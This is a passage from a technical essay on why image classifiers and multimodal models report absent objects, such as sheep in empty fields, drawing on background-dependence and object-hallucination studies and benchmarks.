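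Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, accept that not all use of context is spurious. They argue that people turn to the surroundings when the object itself is unclear, whereas today's models use them indiscriminately. That seems broadly right, but they did not measure this in people. Biederman and colleagues' results also count somewhat against it, because students found oddly placed objects harder to detect even when the objects were large and the students were looking straight at them.

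Time may account for much of the difference. Biederman and colleagues note that an observer can often correct a false alarm by taking a second look. Their students saw each drawing for only 150 milliseconds, too briefly to look again. Shane had time to zoom in, and she found no sheep. A network of the kind Microsoft described in 2016 processes the image once and returns its scores.

This is also why a score of 0.52 can be correct for a collection of photographs but badly wrong for one of them. About half of the grassy training photographs without a detected shape do contain sheep, so the score is correct for that group as a whole. If someone has searched a photograph of a hillside at full zoom and found no sheep, the correct figure for that photograph is close to zero. A calibrated model can still make this error, because calibration requires only that about 52 per cent of the labels with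 a score of 0.52 are right, not that the model can separate fields with tiny sheep from fields with none.

### The same score in a different collection

So far the model has at least been right on average. It stops being right on average when the photographs come from somewhere else.

Suppose that the users of a service send it 1,000 photographs with grass, and that only 5 per cent of them contain sheep. In the training set, 68 per cent of the grassy photographs did. Suppose also that the shape detector works as well as before, so that it fires on half of the photographs with sheep and on 1 per cent of the others. (The 5 per cent is as invented as everything else in the example.)

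| Cues in the users' photographs | With sheep | Without sheep | Share with sheep | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and a detected shape | 25 | 9.5 | 72% | 0.99 |
| Grass, no detected shape | 25 | 940.5 | 2.6% | 0.52 |

For a field with no detected sheep, the right figure is now

$$\frac{25}{25+940.5}\approx 0.026$$

and the model still gives 0.52, because its weights reflect the proportions in the training set. With a threshold of 0.5, it would tag all 1,000 photographs "sheep" and be right about 50 of them. Taken together, its scores imply that about 530 of the photographs contain sheep.

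The same result follows from a general rule, which is easier to write with odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its absence. Let $\pi$ be the share of grassy photographs that contain sheep, and $p$ the right score for a grassy photograph with given cues. If the cues behave the same way in both collections, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

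The old odds of sheep in a field with no detected shape were 475 to 445.5, or 1.07. The odds of sheep among grassy photographs then fell from 2.11 to 0.053, a factor of 40. Dividing 1.07 by 40 gives correct odds of 0.027, or a probability of 2.6 per cent. The model's odds are therefore 40 times too high for every grassy photograph, including those that do contain sheep. When it detects a shape on grass, the model gives a 99 per cent probability of sheep, but the correct probability is 72 per cent.

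The weak point is the assumption that the cues behave the same way. If users mostly photograph sheep from close up, the detector will find more of them, and a field where it finds nothing will be even less likely to contain any. If they mostly photograph distant flocks, 2.6 per cent is too low, but the true figure can't be above about 5 per cent unless the detector is more likely to report sheep in fields without them than in fields with them.

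Other parts of the scenery can push the score well above 0.52. Suppose stone walls and hills are each three times as common in the training photographs of sheep on grass as in those of grass alone, and that within each set the walls, the hills and the detector's result are independent of one another. A wall then triples the odds of sheep, which raises the empty field's score to 0.76, and a hill behind the wall raises it to 0.91, although nothing in the picture resembles an animal. Each step in the calculation is correct for the training set, but among the users' photographs the correct probability of sheep for the same picture would be 19 per cent.

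The model also can't detect the change from a single photograph, because an empty field looks the same whether it comes from a collection with many sheep or few. A developer who knew the new proportion could correct for it by lowering the grass weight from 5.9 to 2.2, less than half the weight of the shape. This wouldn't change the scores of photographs without grass. But one service has many customers. A grass weight of 5.9 might be about right for a sheep breeders' magazine, while even 2.2 would be too high for a golf club, so a model with one fixed grass weight can't be calibrated for both.

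### What the output layer does to the score

The last step inside the network also matters. There the network has computed a number $z_k$ for each class $k$ that it knows and has to convert these numbers into scores. Many classifiers, including the usual ImageNet models, do this with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The scores always add up to 1, so softmax divides the whole probability among the known classes even if the picture shows none of them. The scores also depend only on the differences between the classes' $z$ values, so adding 10 to every $z$ leaves them unchanged.

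Suppose a model has only three classes: sheep, cat and car. Given a picture of an empty field, it computes −2 for sheep, −5 for cat and −6 for car. Softmax turns these into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The high score for "sheep" means only that the picture matches "sheep" better than "cat" or "car", which is true of a picture of a field.

The alternative is to convert each number separately with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the formula from the earlier example. The same three numbers become 0.12, 0.007 and 0.002. All three are low, so the service can leave the picture without a label. This comparison is slightly biased against softmax, because training with softmax does nothing to make the general level of a network's numbers meaningful. Adding a fourth class, "none of these", with a $z$ of 0 would also lower the softmax score for sheep to 0.12, but the network would need training pictures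 for that class.

Softmax probably did not cause the false sheep labels that Shane reported, because Microsoft's 2016 design scored each word separately. It may have contributed to the false hummingbird labels for empty feeders, since an ImageNet model must divide its probability among 1,000 classes whatever the picture shows.

Separate scores can all be low only if the network has learned from pictures that don't contain the labeled objects. If every training photograph contained sheep, the network could reduce its loss almost to zero by giving every picture a sheep score close to 1.

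The training images without sheep must also include empty fields, because only those lower the grass weight. Without the 450 empty fields in the invented training set, that weight would keep rising, more and more slowly, and the score for a bare field would approach 1. A network can therefore learn from thousands of kitchens and streets that sheep are often absent, give those scenes suitably low scores, and still give an empty hillside a score near 1.

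### How a caption removes the doubt

A customer who sees the tag "sheep" with a score of 0.52 can at least tell that the label is uncertain. In the Microsoft design, captions don't include the scores of single words, so someone who reads "sheep grazing on a hillside" can't tell whether the network gave "sheep" 0.52 or 0.99.

The language model's training captions are also mostly plain statements, so they contain few examples of how to express doubt. The model may also add a verb such as "grazing", which suggests that an observer saw the animals graze, but the word may be there only because it often follows "sheep" in captions.

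Tran and colleagues' system attached a confidence score to the caption, but that score applies to the whole sentence. If the hillside, the grass and the weather are right and only the sheep are wrong, the score can't show which noun is wrong. Someone who hears the caption through a screen reader may not get the score, and can't check the caption against the picture.

### Why a check for unfamiliar pictures may not help

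Developers sometimes add a check that is supposed to catch pictures for which the model's scores mean little. The check measures how closely each picture resembles the training data and rejects those below a cut-off, which developers usually set so that 95 per cent of ordinary pictures pass. Its false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also pass, and a good check keeps this rate close to zero.

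Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested such checks on a problem very similar to the empty field. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each kind of bird appeared on its usual background. Then they tested the checks on scenes of water and land with no birds. None of the networks' labels fit these pictures, so the checks should have rejected all of them.

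When the bird and the background matched in 50 per cent of the training pictures, so that the background gave no clue to the bird, 59.89 per cent of the birdless scenes passed. When they matched in 70 per cent of the pictures, 74.22 per cent of the scenes passed, and when they matched in 90 per cent, 74.39 per cent did.

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation in training makes the check much worse. Their results for the birdless scenes support this only weakly. Each figure is an average over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, nearly as large as the whole rise. Almost all of that rise comes as the correlation goes from 50 to 70 per cent. The evidence is better for pictures of unrelated things, such as house numbers. On average, about 19 per cent of these passed the check at the weakest correlation and 51 per cent at the strongest.

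The 59.89 per cent figure shows that most of the failure doesn't depend on the correlation. A lake without a bird resembles a training picture of a lake with a bird, even if the network hasn't learned to treat the lake as a clue.

Once a birdless scene had passed, the background largely determined its label. The networks labelled 93.9 per cent of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7 per cent of the land scenes as landbirds. Every answer was wrong because only those two labels were available, but a network that ignored the background would have been unlikely to match it so consistently.

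The same thing happened with faces. Ming and colleagues trained networks to distinguish grey hair from other hair on a collection of pictures in which 82.9 per cent of the grey-haired people were men. They then tested the networks on pictures of bald men. About 71 per cent of these pictures passed the check, and the networks labelled 86.5 per cent of the men as grey-haired.

These results come from one type of check, and other types use different information. Ming and colleagues compared five of them on the bird networks, with bird and background matching in 70 per cent of the training pictures:

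| Check | What it uses | Birdless scenes that pass | Unrelated pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The highest class score | 74.68% | 47.53% |
| ODIN | The highest class score, after adjustments | 77.25% | 34.06% |
| Energy | The numbers before softmax | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the typical features of each class | 69.35% | 0.80% |
| Gram matrix | How features occur together | 58.25% | 0.65% |

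The two checks that use the network's internal features reject almost every unrelated picture, but they let through well over half of the birdless scenes. A better measure of familiarity therefore leaves most of the problem of empty scenes unsolved. Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the data, that a classifier gives arbitrarily high confidence to some inputs that have the background but no bird.

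The check would probably work less well for a tagging service. In the bird experiment, a lake without a bird is outside the task because neither label fits. But for a service with the tags "grass", "hill" and "sky", an empty field is an ordinary picture, and the training set may well include some. The check would be right to accept it, since those three tags would be correct and only "sheep" would be wrong.

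## How strongly do image classifiers depend on the background?

The answer depends on which of three things one measures: whether backgrounds carry information about objects, whether models use that information, or whether a background alone is enough to produce a label. Backgrounds do carry information, and all the classifiers in the experiments below use it. When an object is moved to an unsuitable scene, they lose anything from a few percentage points to most of their accuracy. But an empty hillside will get the tag "sheep" only if the background is enough by itself. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that it is enough for a hundred features in ImageNet, though they used pictures chosen because models failed on them.

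### What a background gives away

A simple way to measure how much a background reveals about the object is to train a network on pictures with the object removed. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a part of ImageNet they sorted into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. They then made altered copies of the set. In one, a black rectangle covers the object; in another, the rectangle is filled with a repeated strip of the surrounding scenery; and in a third, only the object's own shape is blacked out.

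Networks trained on these copies labelled roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. They did about as well on the original pictures as on the altered ones.

Not all of the background-trained networks' lead over guessing comes from the scenery. A black outline still shows the object's shape, and a black rectangle shows its size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds, and it still labelled about 23 per cent of the rectangle pictures correctly. If the background-trained networks used the rectangles equally well, that would explain roughly a third of their lead. The rest is still large, and because it depends mainly on the photographs, newer networks don't make it out of date.

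### What ordinary classifiers do with it

A network that has only scenery to learn from will of course learn from scenery. It is more telling to train a network on whole pictures and then change the scene. Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, which came either from a picture of the same class or from one of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two is the background gap. They compared models trained on all of ImageNet with models trained only on the nine broad classes. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network:

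| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only, tiled | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. The random backgrounds seem to be drawn from all nine classes, including the object's own, so one in nine would still match. If so, the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds would be about an eighth larger.

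The last row of the table is perhaps more surprising. The network on the right trained on whole pictures, objects included, yet it did about as well on bare scenery as the networks trained only on bare scenery. The low figure for the ImageNet model is harder to interpret. That model chooses among 1,000 classes, some of which name scenery, so it may label a picture of a beach with the bird removed "seashore", which is sensible but isn't one of the nine classes.

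Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why training on ImageNet shrinks the gap, but left the question open. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap slightly, by 2.3 points. Using sixteen times as many pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

They also report that models need the background to classify about 35 per cent of the pictures correctly. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every picture that a model labelled correctly when whole but wrongly once the object was on a random background. Some of those failures must come from rough cutting or from a misleading new scene. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they could find at least one background that made a model report the background's class instead, though this is a worst-case figure. One insect background made a model label 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects.

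More recent models can also sometimes identify a missing object from the background alone, on a much harder task. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and gave the empty scenes to 35 models. On average, six representative models picked the missing object's exact class from 1,000 options in 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. When their first answer was wrong, it was one of the 25 classes most similar to the missing object about a quarter of the time, nearly nine times as often as chance would predict.

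These answers count as false detections, but an ImageNet model has to give one of its 1,000 labels, and few of them fit an empty scene. The 13.3 per cent figure therefore shows that models learn from ordinary training which scenery goes with which object, but it is weak evidence about how a tagging service behaves.

### Scenes that suit the object less and less

Missed detections also have a standard example, a cow on a beach. Neuhaus and colleagues cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, as showing that a classifier failed to recognise such a cow, and they attribute the failure to the missing grass. But a beach is an extreme change of scene, and the example doesn't show what happens when the background is only slightly unusual for a cow.

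Bersch and colleagues built a scale to answer this. They took 260 of their empty scenes and pasted in cut-out objects from 918 classes, which gave 953,862 pictures. For each picture they measured the distance between two classes, that of the pasted object and that of the object the scene originally contained. The measure comes from the last layer of a classifier, where each class $i$ has a list of weights $u_i$ for the features that count for or against it:

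$$D_{ij} = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The distance is small when the classifier uses mostly the same features as evidence for both classes. They averaged this distance over ten classifiers and ranked the classes by it. In a scene that once contained a hen, other birds rank near the top.

All 35 models did worse as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest, depending on the model, with an average drop of 14.5 points. After Bersch and colleagues controlled for the size and position of the objects, and for some scenes and cut-outs being harder than others, 9.9 of those 14.5 points remained. The decline does not include the accuracy lost to the pasting itself, because even the nearest pictures are composites.

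How steadily accuracy declines depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues measured it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, accuracy fell and then rose again. When they measured it by how alike the pictures of two classes look, accuracy ended about two points higher than it began. They argue that a classifier's weights are the right basis for the scale because they reflect what the classifier has to tell apart. That is reasonable, but it makes the result somewhat less surprising, because it means classifiers struggle most with combinations that classifiers treat as unrelated. The result isn't simply circular, because accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points in 21 models from families that weren't used to build the scale.

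Accuracy tended to fall with distance in 184 of the 260 scenes and to rise in the other 76. Most of the strongest declines were in natural scenes, while the scenes where accuracy rose more often showed roads, rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more uniform and so create stronger expectations, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, an open hillside should create some of the strongest expectations of any scene.

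They also looked for the stage at which one model, a vision transformer, loses the object. This type of network divides a picture into patches (here 196) and collects the evidence from them in a summary, which determines the label. In some of the errors, many patches still favoured the correct class at the end, but the summary didn't. In these cases the correct class was among the model's top five answers 98.7 per cent of the time. Most of the decline with distance, however, came from pictures in which few patches favoured the object. The evidence in those pictures was weak from the start, so a better way of combining it would not have corrected the label.

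### Small objects

An object in ImageNet fills about half of the picture on average and is usually near the middle. A flock on a distant hillside is small and off-centre, so a 6-point gap for ImageNet objects may be a poor guide to how classifiers handle it. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested whether size and position matter. They used software to paint the objects out of ImageNet pictures, then pasted each object back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own empty background or a random one. They call the resulting dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet.

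These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network that labels 85.9 per cent of the untouched pictures correctly:

| Share of the picture that the object fills | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

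When the object is in the centre of the picture, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points if the object fills a quarter of the picture and by 39 points if it fills a sixteenth. The object's position matters much less than its size. These results agree with the hypothetical sheep example, in which grass gained its weight from the flocks that the shape detector missed.

The 59.6 per cent overstates how often the model recognised the object. A model that ignored the small object completely could still get some of these pictures right from the background, as it does when the object is missing. The 39 points therefore combine the effect of losing a suitable background with the effect of adding an unsuitable one, and the experiment can't separate the two.

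Fatima and colleagues also tested which classes ConvNeXt-Base could still identify from the empty backgrounds. Snorkel, bobsled, gondola, volleyball and canoe were among the easiest. The hardest were nearly all dog breeds, which makes sense because you can't tell from a lawn whether the missing dog was a Maltese or a Shih-Tzu. A broad label such as "sheep" is probably easier to guess from scenery than a particular breed of sheep.

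The researchers then put objects from ten of the hard classes in front of backgrounds that strongly suggest a particular object, such as a bobsled run or a volleyball court. When the object was in the corner and filled a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 79.8 per cent on its own background and 17.0 per cent on these. A dog that size is easy to see, so the background must have influenced the result more than the visible object did.

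### What cutting and painting do to a picture

All of these experiments use altered pictures, and the alterations have effects of their own. In the ResNet-50 table, the ImageNet model lost 13.9 points when Xiao and colleagues moved an object to another background from its own class, more than twice the model's background gap. Some of this loss may come from losing helpful details of the original scene, but ragged edges and remnants of the old background must contribute. This is why they measured the gap between two sets of pasted pictures rather than between pasted pictures and originals.

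Software that paints out objects has learned from photographs what usually belongs in a gap, so it may fill a hole in a flower with something like an insect. Xiao and colleagues avoided it for that reason and used the cruder tiles. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic painting often left repeated textures, impossible structures or remains of the object, so they had a person supervise it and discarded the failures. Fatima and colleagues relied on automatic painting. They acknowledge that objects without a box in ImageNet's annotations stay in the background, and that the painted pictures still contain clues to the original class.

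The results also depend on how the objects are cut out. Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, which include a little of the original scenery. When they used outlines instead, ConvNeXt-Base did worse everywhere, which they attribute to poor outlines of small, thin objects such as insects. That can't easily explain why, at the two larger sizes, the drop for central objects was greater on random backgrounds than on the original ones (24.5 points versus 12.0 at the largest size). More likely, the scenery in the rectangles had been helping the model, in which case the main table understates how much these models depend on the background.

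Pasted objects can also appear to float, or have the wrong lighting and scale. Bersch and colleagues found that sharp edges made almost no difference to the decline, but they can't rule out that some objects look wrong in some scenes. The cleanest way to avoid these problems is to use unedited photographs that show the background without the object.

### Real photographs without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues built a set of photographs, Spurious ImageNet, to test whether the background alone can trigger a label, which is the claim that matters most for empty fields. Two people first used one model's internal features to identify 322 spurious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each of 100 of these features, the team then collected 75 photographs from OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million pictures. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and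 not the object. The set includes feeders and red flowers without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and house fronts along rivers without gondolas. The koala class is closest to the sheep case because its spurious feature is plants such as eucalyptus.

A picture could also enter the set only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong. The set is therefore good evidence that the error occurs in real photographs and in several models at once, but it can't be used to estimate how common the error is. A model that fails on half of the koala pictures would not necessarily report koalas in half of all eucalyptus groves, because the set leaves out pictures of groves that fewer than two classifiers got wrong.

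The score for this test is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For each class, it compares two sets of pictures, those with only the feature and ImageNet's test pictures of the real object. If $s$ is the model's score for "hummingbird", then

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(\text{picture of a hummingbird})>s(\text{picture of a feeder alone})\big)$$

for one picture drawn at random from each set, with ties counting half. A model that always scores the real bird higher gets 1, and a model that can't tell the two sets apart gets 0.5. Neuhaus and colleagues average this over the 100 classes.

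ConvNeXt-L, a larger version of ConvNeXt-Base, scores 0.803 when trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. This means that, on average, the model scores a picture with only the feature higher than a picture of the real object about one time in five. This is poor for a model that labels 84.8 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

The AUC compares scores with each other, not with a threshold. Suppose a model gave every real hummingbird a score of 0.99 and every bare feeder 0.90. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would still label every feeder "hummingbird". A high AUC means that some threshold could separate the two sets, but the model's users may not know what it is. Neuhaus and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the higher values.

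The selection of pictures could also distort comparisons between models, because a model used to choose the pictures is at a disadvantage. The lowest value, 0.630, belongs to the network whose features were used to rank the pictures, an adversarially robust ResNet-50 (one trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to the pixels). Another robust ResNet-50, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only 0.651, so the selection can't be the main reason for these low values. Adversarially robust training may itself increase the use of spurious features.

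### Do larger training sets help?

They help somewhat, and it seems to matter what labels they have. Many models now train first on a large collection (pre-training) and then briefly on the classes they are meant to recognise (fine-tuning). Neuhaus and colleagues compared several such models:

| Model | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
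| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two billion captioned pictures, then the 1,000 classes | 0.912 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.851 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 million pictures, then the 1,000 classes | 0.804 |
| ResNet-50 | One billion Instagram pictures, then the 1,000 classes | 0.850 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Pre-training on it cuts ConvNeXt-L's share of wrong orderings from about 20 to 9 per cent, though fine-tuning reverses part of this improvement. The CLIP model, trained on two billion captioned pictures, does no better than that. For ResNet-50, using the Instagram pictures made no difference, and using the 100 million pictures was associated with a lower score. The training methods also differ, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data.

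ImageNet-21k probably does better because it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Photographs labelled "bird feeder" weaken the link between feeders and hummingbirds, just as empty fields weaken the link between grass and sheep in the invented example. A billion more pictures don't help much if few of them show the feature alone under its own label. This explanation also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that more pictures of the same classes left the background gap unchanged.

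Extra classes aren't a cure, though. The ConvNeXt-Base model that lost 39 points on small objects had the benefit of the larger ImageNet too.

More accurate models use the background too. Among the ImageNet models that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2020, the more accurate ones were generally better at classifying bare backgrounds and also less easily misled by wrong ones. Newer results look similar. BEiT models, a family of vision transformers, are among the best at naming the missing object in the empty scenes of Bersch and colleagues, and a large BEiT has one of the higher scores on Spurious ImageNet, 0.921. A model can evidently learn what a scene usually contains and still give more weight to what is actually there.

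### How many ordinary errors does this explain?

Spurious ImageNet can't give a rate, but one could instead count how many of the mistakes that models make on ImageNet's ordinary test pictures are due to the surroundings. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this and applies it to 962 models. The program first removes apparent errors that are really faults in the labels, such as a correct report of a second object. It then tries a series of explanations for the remaining errors, starting with the most harmless, such as confusing two similar breeds.

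The program classifies an error as a spurious correlation if the wrong label often occurs together with one of the correct labels in other pictures. One example is a photograph of a ski mask in front of the Alps that a model labels "ski", although it shows no skis. Spurious correlations account for up to 15 per cent of the best models' errors on artifacts, the human-made things among ImageNet's classes. The share is much smaller for animals and other organisms. The share for artifacts rises as models become more accurate, probably because other errors disappear faster.

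The best models label more than 95 per cent of pictures correctly by this way of counting. If that holds for artifacts too, the 15 per cent of errors attributed to the surroundings would amount to fewer than one picture in a hundred.

Even that estimate is uncertain. For one model, Peychev and colleagues could compare the program's results with those of a panel of experts who had sorted the same errors by hand. The experts attributed 52 errors to spurious correlation and the program 31, but only 7 errors were in both groups. The program can both overcount and undercount these errors. It can overcount because two objects may often occur together without the model having used one as evidence for the other. It can undercount because it stops at the first explanation that fits, so it will miss some errors caused by the surroundings. It also leaves out missed detections, such as the cow on the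 beach.

A more basic limitation for empty fields is that the method recognises a spurious correlation only between two ImageNet classes, and grass isn't one of them. Peychev and colleagues mention a model that reports an ox when shown only a green pasture, but their program has no pair linking pasture to oxen.

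## Do current multimodal models still make this mistake?

The multimodal models that researchers have tested still make this mistake. They report an absent object several times as often when its usual surroundings are in the picture as when they aren't. When the surroundings are there, the models report the object in up to about a fifth of the pictures on average. Most of the tests cover small, openly available models, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial models of 2026.

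Most multimodal models have two main parts. A vision encoder, a network much like the classifiers described so far, divides the picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model takes these lists and the user's question and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on how probable it is given everything before it.

Either the encoder or the language model can cause a current model to report sheep that are not there. The encoder may convert a bare hillside into much the same numbers as a hillside with a flock. Or it may represent the bare hillside correctly, and the language model adds sheep because hills and sheep often occur together in the text it learned from. Microsoft's early captioning system had a weak form of the second problem, since its language model could add words that its detectors had not produced. A current model has learned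 from far more text and often writes several sentences, so a phrase such as "a stone wall crosses the pasture" can make "sheep" more probable in the next sentence.

The question has an effect of its own. A tagging service scores every word it knows, but a user who asks "Is there a sheep in the image?" has already put the word "sheep" into the input, and some models lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the picture shows. In the earlier notation, with a constant $b$ and weights for the animal and the grass, this adds a term for the wording:

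$$z = b + a\,x_{\text{shape}} + g\,x_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{question}}$$

A real model doesn't separate these terms, but the sum shows why many wrong "yes" answers aren't enough to conclude that the grass caused them. A large $w$ could produce them even if $g$ is small.

### From captions to yes-or-no questions

The usual measurements began with captions. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues compared the objects in a model's captions with those that annotators had marked in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

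$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

$\text{CHAIR}_s$ depends heavily on how much a model writes, since a caption that names twelve objects has more chances to name an absent one than a caption that names two. POPE, which Yifan Li, Yifan Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), avoids this by using yes-or-no questions, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

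The last of these choices is a rough test of context. But an object that often appears with those in the picture may also look like something in it, and POPE doesn't compare pictures with and without a particular cue.

### The same question with and without the cue

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates that comparison. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. In response to further questions, GPT-4 removes parts of the object itself, things that look like it, and things a program couldn't locate, such as sunlight. OWLv2, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a short text names, then scores every picture for each thing left on the list. The researchers take the pictures with the highest and lowest scores, 50 or 100 of each, and ask the model being tested whether the object is there, wording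 the question three ways.

If none of the pictures contains the object, every "yes" is a false detection. The effect of a cue $f$ is the difference between two hallucination rates:

$$\text{gap}(f)=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, no cue})$$

The procedure computes this gap for every cue and reports the largest. For pictures that do contain the object, it also measures how much more often the model detects the object when the cue is present.

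The table below shows averages over all kinds of object. The ImageNet columns cover the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues used in Spurious ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
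| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The row for Qwen 3.5, a model from February 2026, probably has its two datasets swapped. Hosseini and colleagues also list the COCO gaps for each object. These average 9.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, which matches its row, but about 16 points for Qwen 3.5, whose row gives 6.5. Swapping the two pairs of rates would also fit the paper's statement that the cue raises the ImageNet rate at least 18-fold. As printed, Qwen 3.5's ImageNet rate rises only about tenfold, from 1.9 to 18.8 per cent. If the pairs are swapped, Qwen 3.5's rate on COCO with the cue is 18.8 per cent, higher than that of the older Qwen2-VL.

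An average over all pictures without the object can easily hide an effect of this size. If the cue appeared in 5 per cent of those pictures, GPT-4o-mini's COCO rates with and without the cue would combine to an overall rate of only 1.9 per cent.

The procedure keeps the largest of many gaps, so part of each gap is due to chance. For missed detections, Hosseini and colleagues estimated the size of that part by putting the pictures in random order 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, this gave average gaps of 8 to 11 points, compared with 15 to 20 for the real cues of the same four models. They give no such baseline for false detections.

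A test that doesn't select the largest gap gives smaller rates but the same pattern. On the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, which show a known feature without its object, Qwen2-VL reported the object in 9.5 per cent of cases, Llama in 11.0, LLaVA in 12.5 and GPT-4o-mini in 3.2. On random ImageNet pictures the rates were 0.3 to 2.2 per cent. (Because of how Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs, these aren't rates for ordinary pictures.)

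The effect also appears outside yes-or-no questions. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8 per cent of pictures with the cue and 1.4 per cent of those without. The share of descriptions that mentioned any absent object rose less, from 39.7 per cent without the cue to 45.8 per cent with it.

They also tried the pictures of cut-out birds on land and water that researchers use to test classifiers, in which only the scenery changes. The Qwen model wrongly reported a waterbird in 36 per cent of the pictures of landbirds on water, compared with 4 per cent of those of landbirds on land. The bird is visible in all of these pictures, so the model is misnaming a real animal, not reporting one in an empty scene.

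### Sheep, hills and other animals

Sheep are among COCO's 80 kinds of object. These are the strongest cues and their gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Cue for reporting absent sheep | Gap | Cue for finding real sheep | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Hill | 6.0 | Path | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Dog | 9.0 | Pasture | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | Hill | 4.7 | Pasture | 15.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Shepherd | 6.3 | Pasture | 9.0 |
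| GPT-4o-mini | Hill | 5.3 | Pasture | 12.0 |

Three of the five models reported absent sheep most readily when the picture contained a hill, which looks a lot like Shane's result. But the sheep test used pictures of other animals, because Hosseini and colleagues tested for each COCO object with pictures of other things in the same broad category. A model that labelled a distant cow on a hill as a sheep would count as making this error, even though the picture did contain an animal. The "dog" cue has the same problem, because some dogs look rather like sheep.

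The gaps are also small enough for chance to matter. GPT-4o-mini was asked about 50 pictures with hills and 50 without, in three wordings each, so its 5.3-point gap amounts to eight extra "yes" answers out of 150. If a model reported sheep in 3 per cent of these pictures regardless of the scenery, and gave the same answer to all three wordings, the largest of 16 random gaps would be around 6 points with sets of 50 pictures and around 4 points with the sets of 100 that the other models had. If it reported sheep in 1 per cent of the pictures, the largest gap would be between 2 and 4 points.

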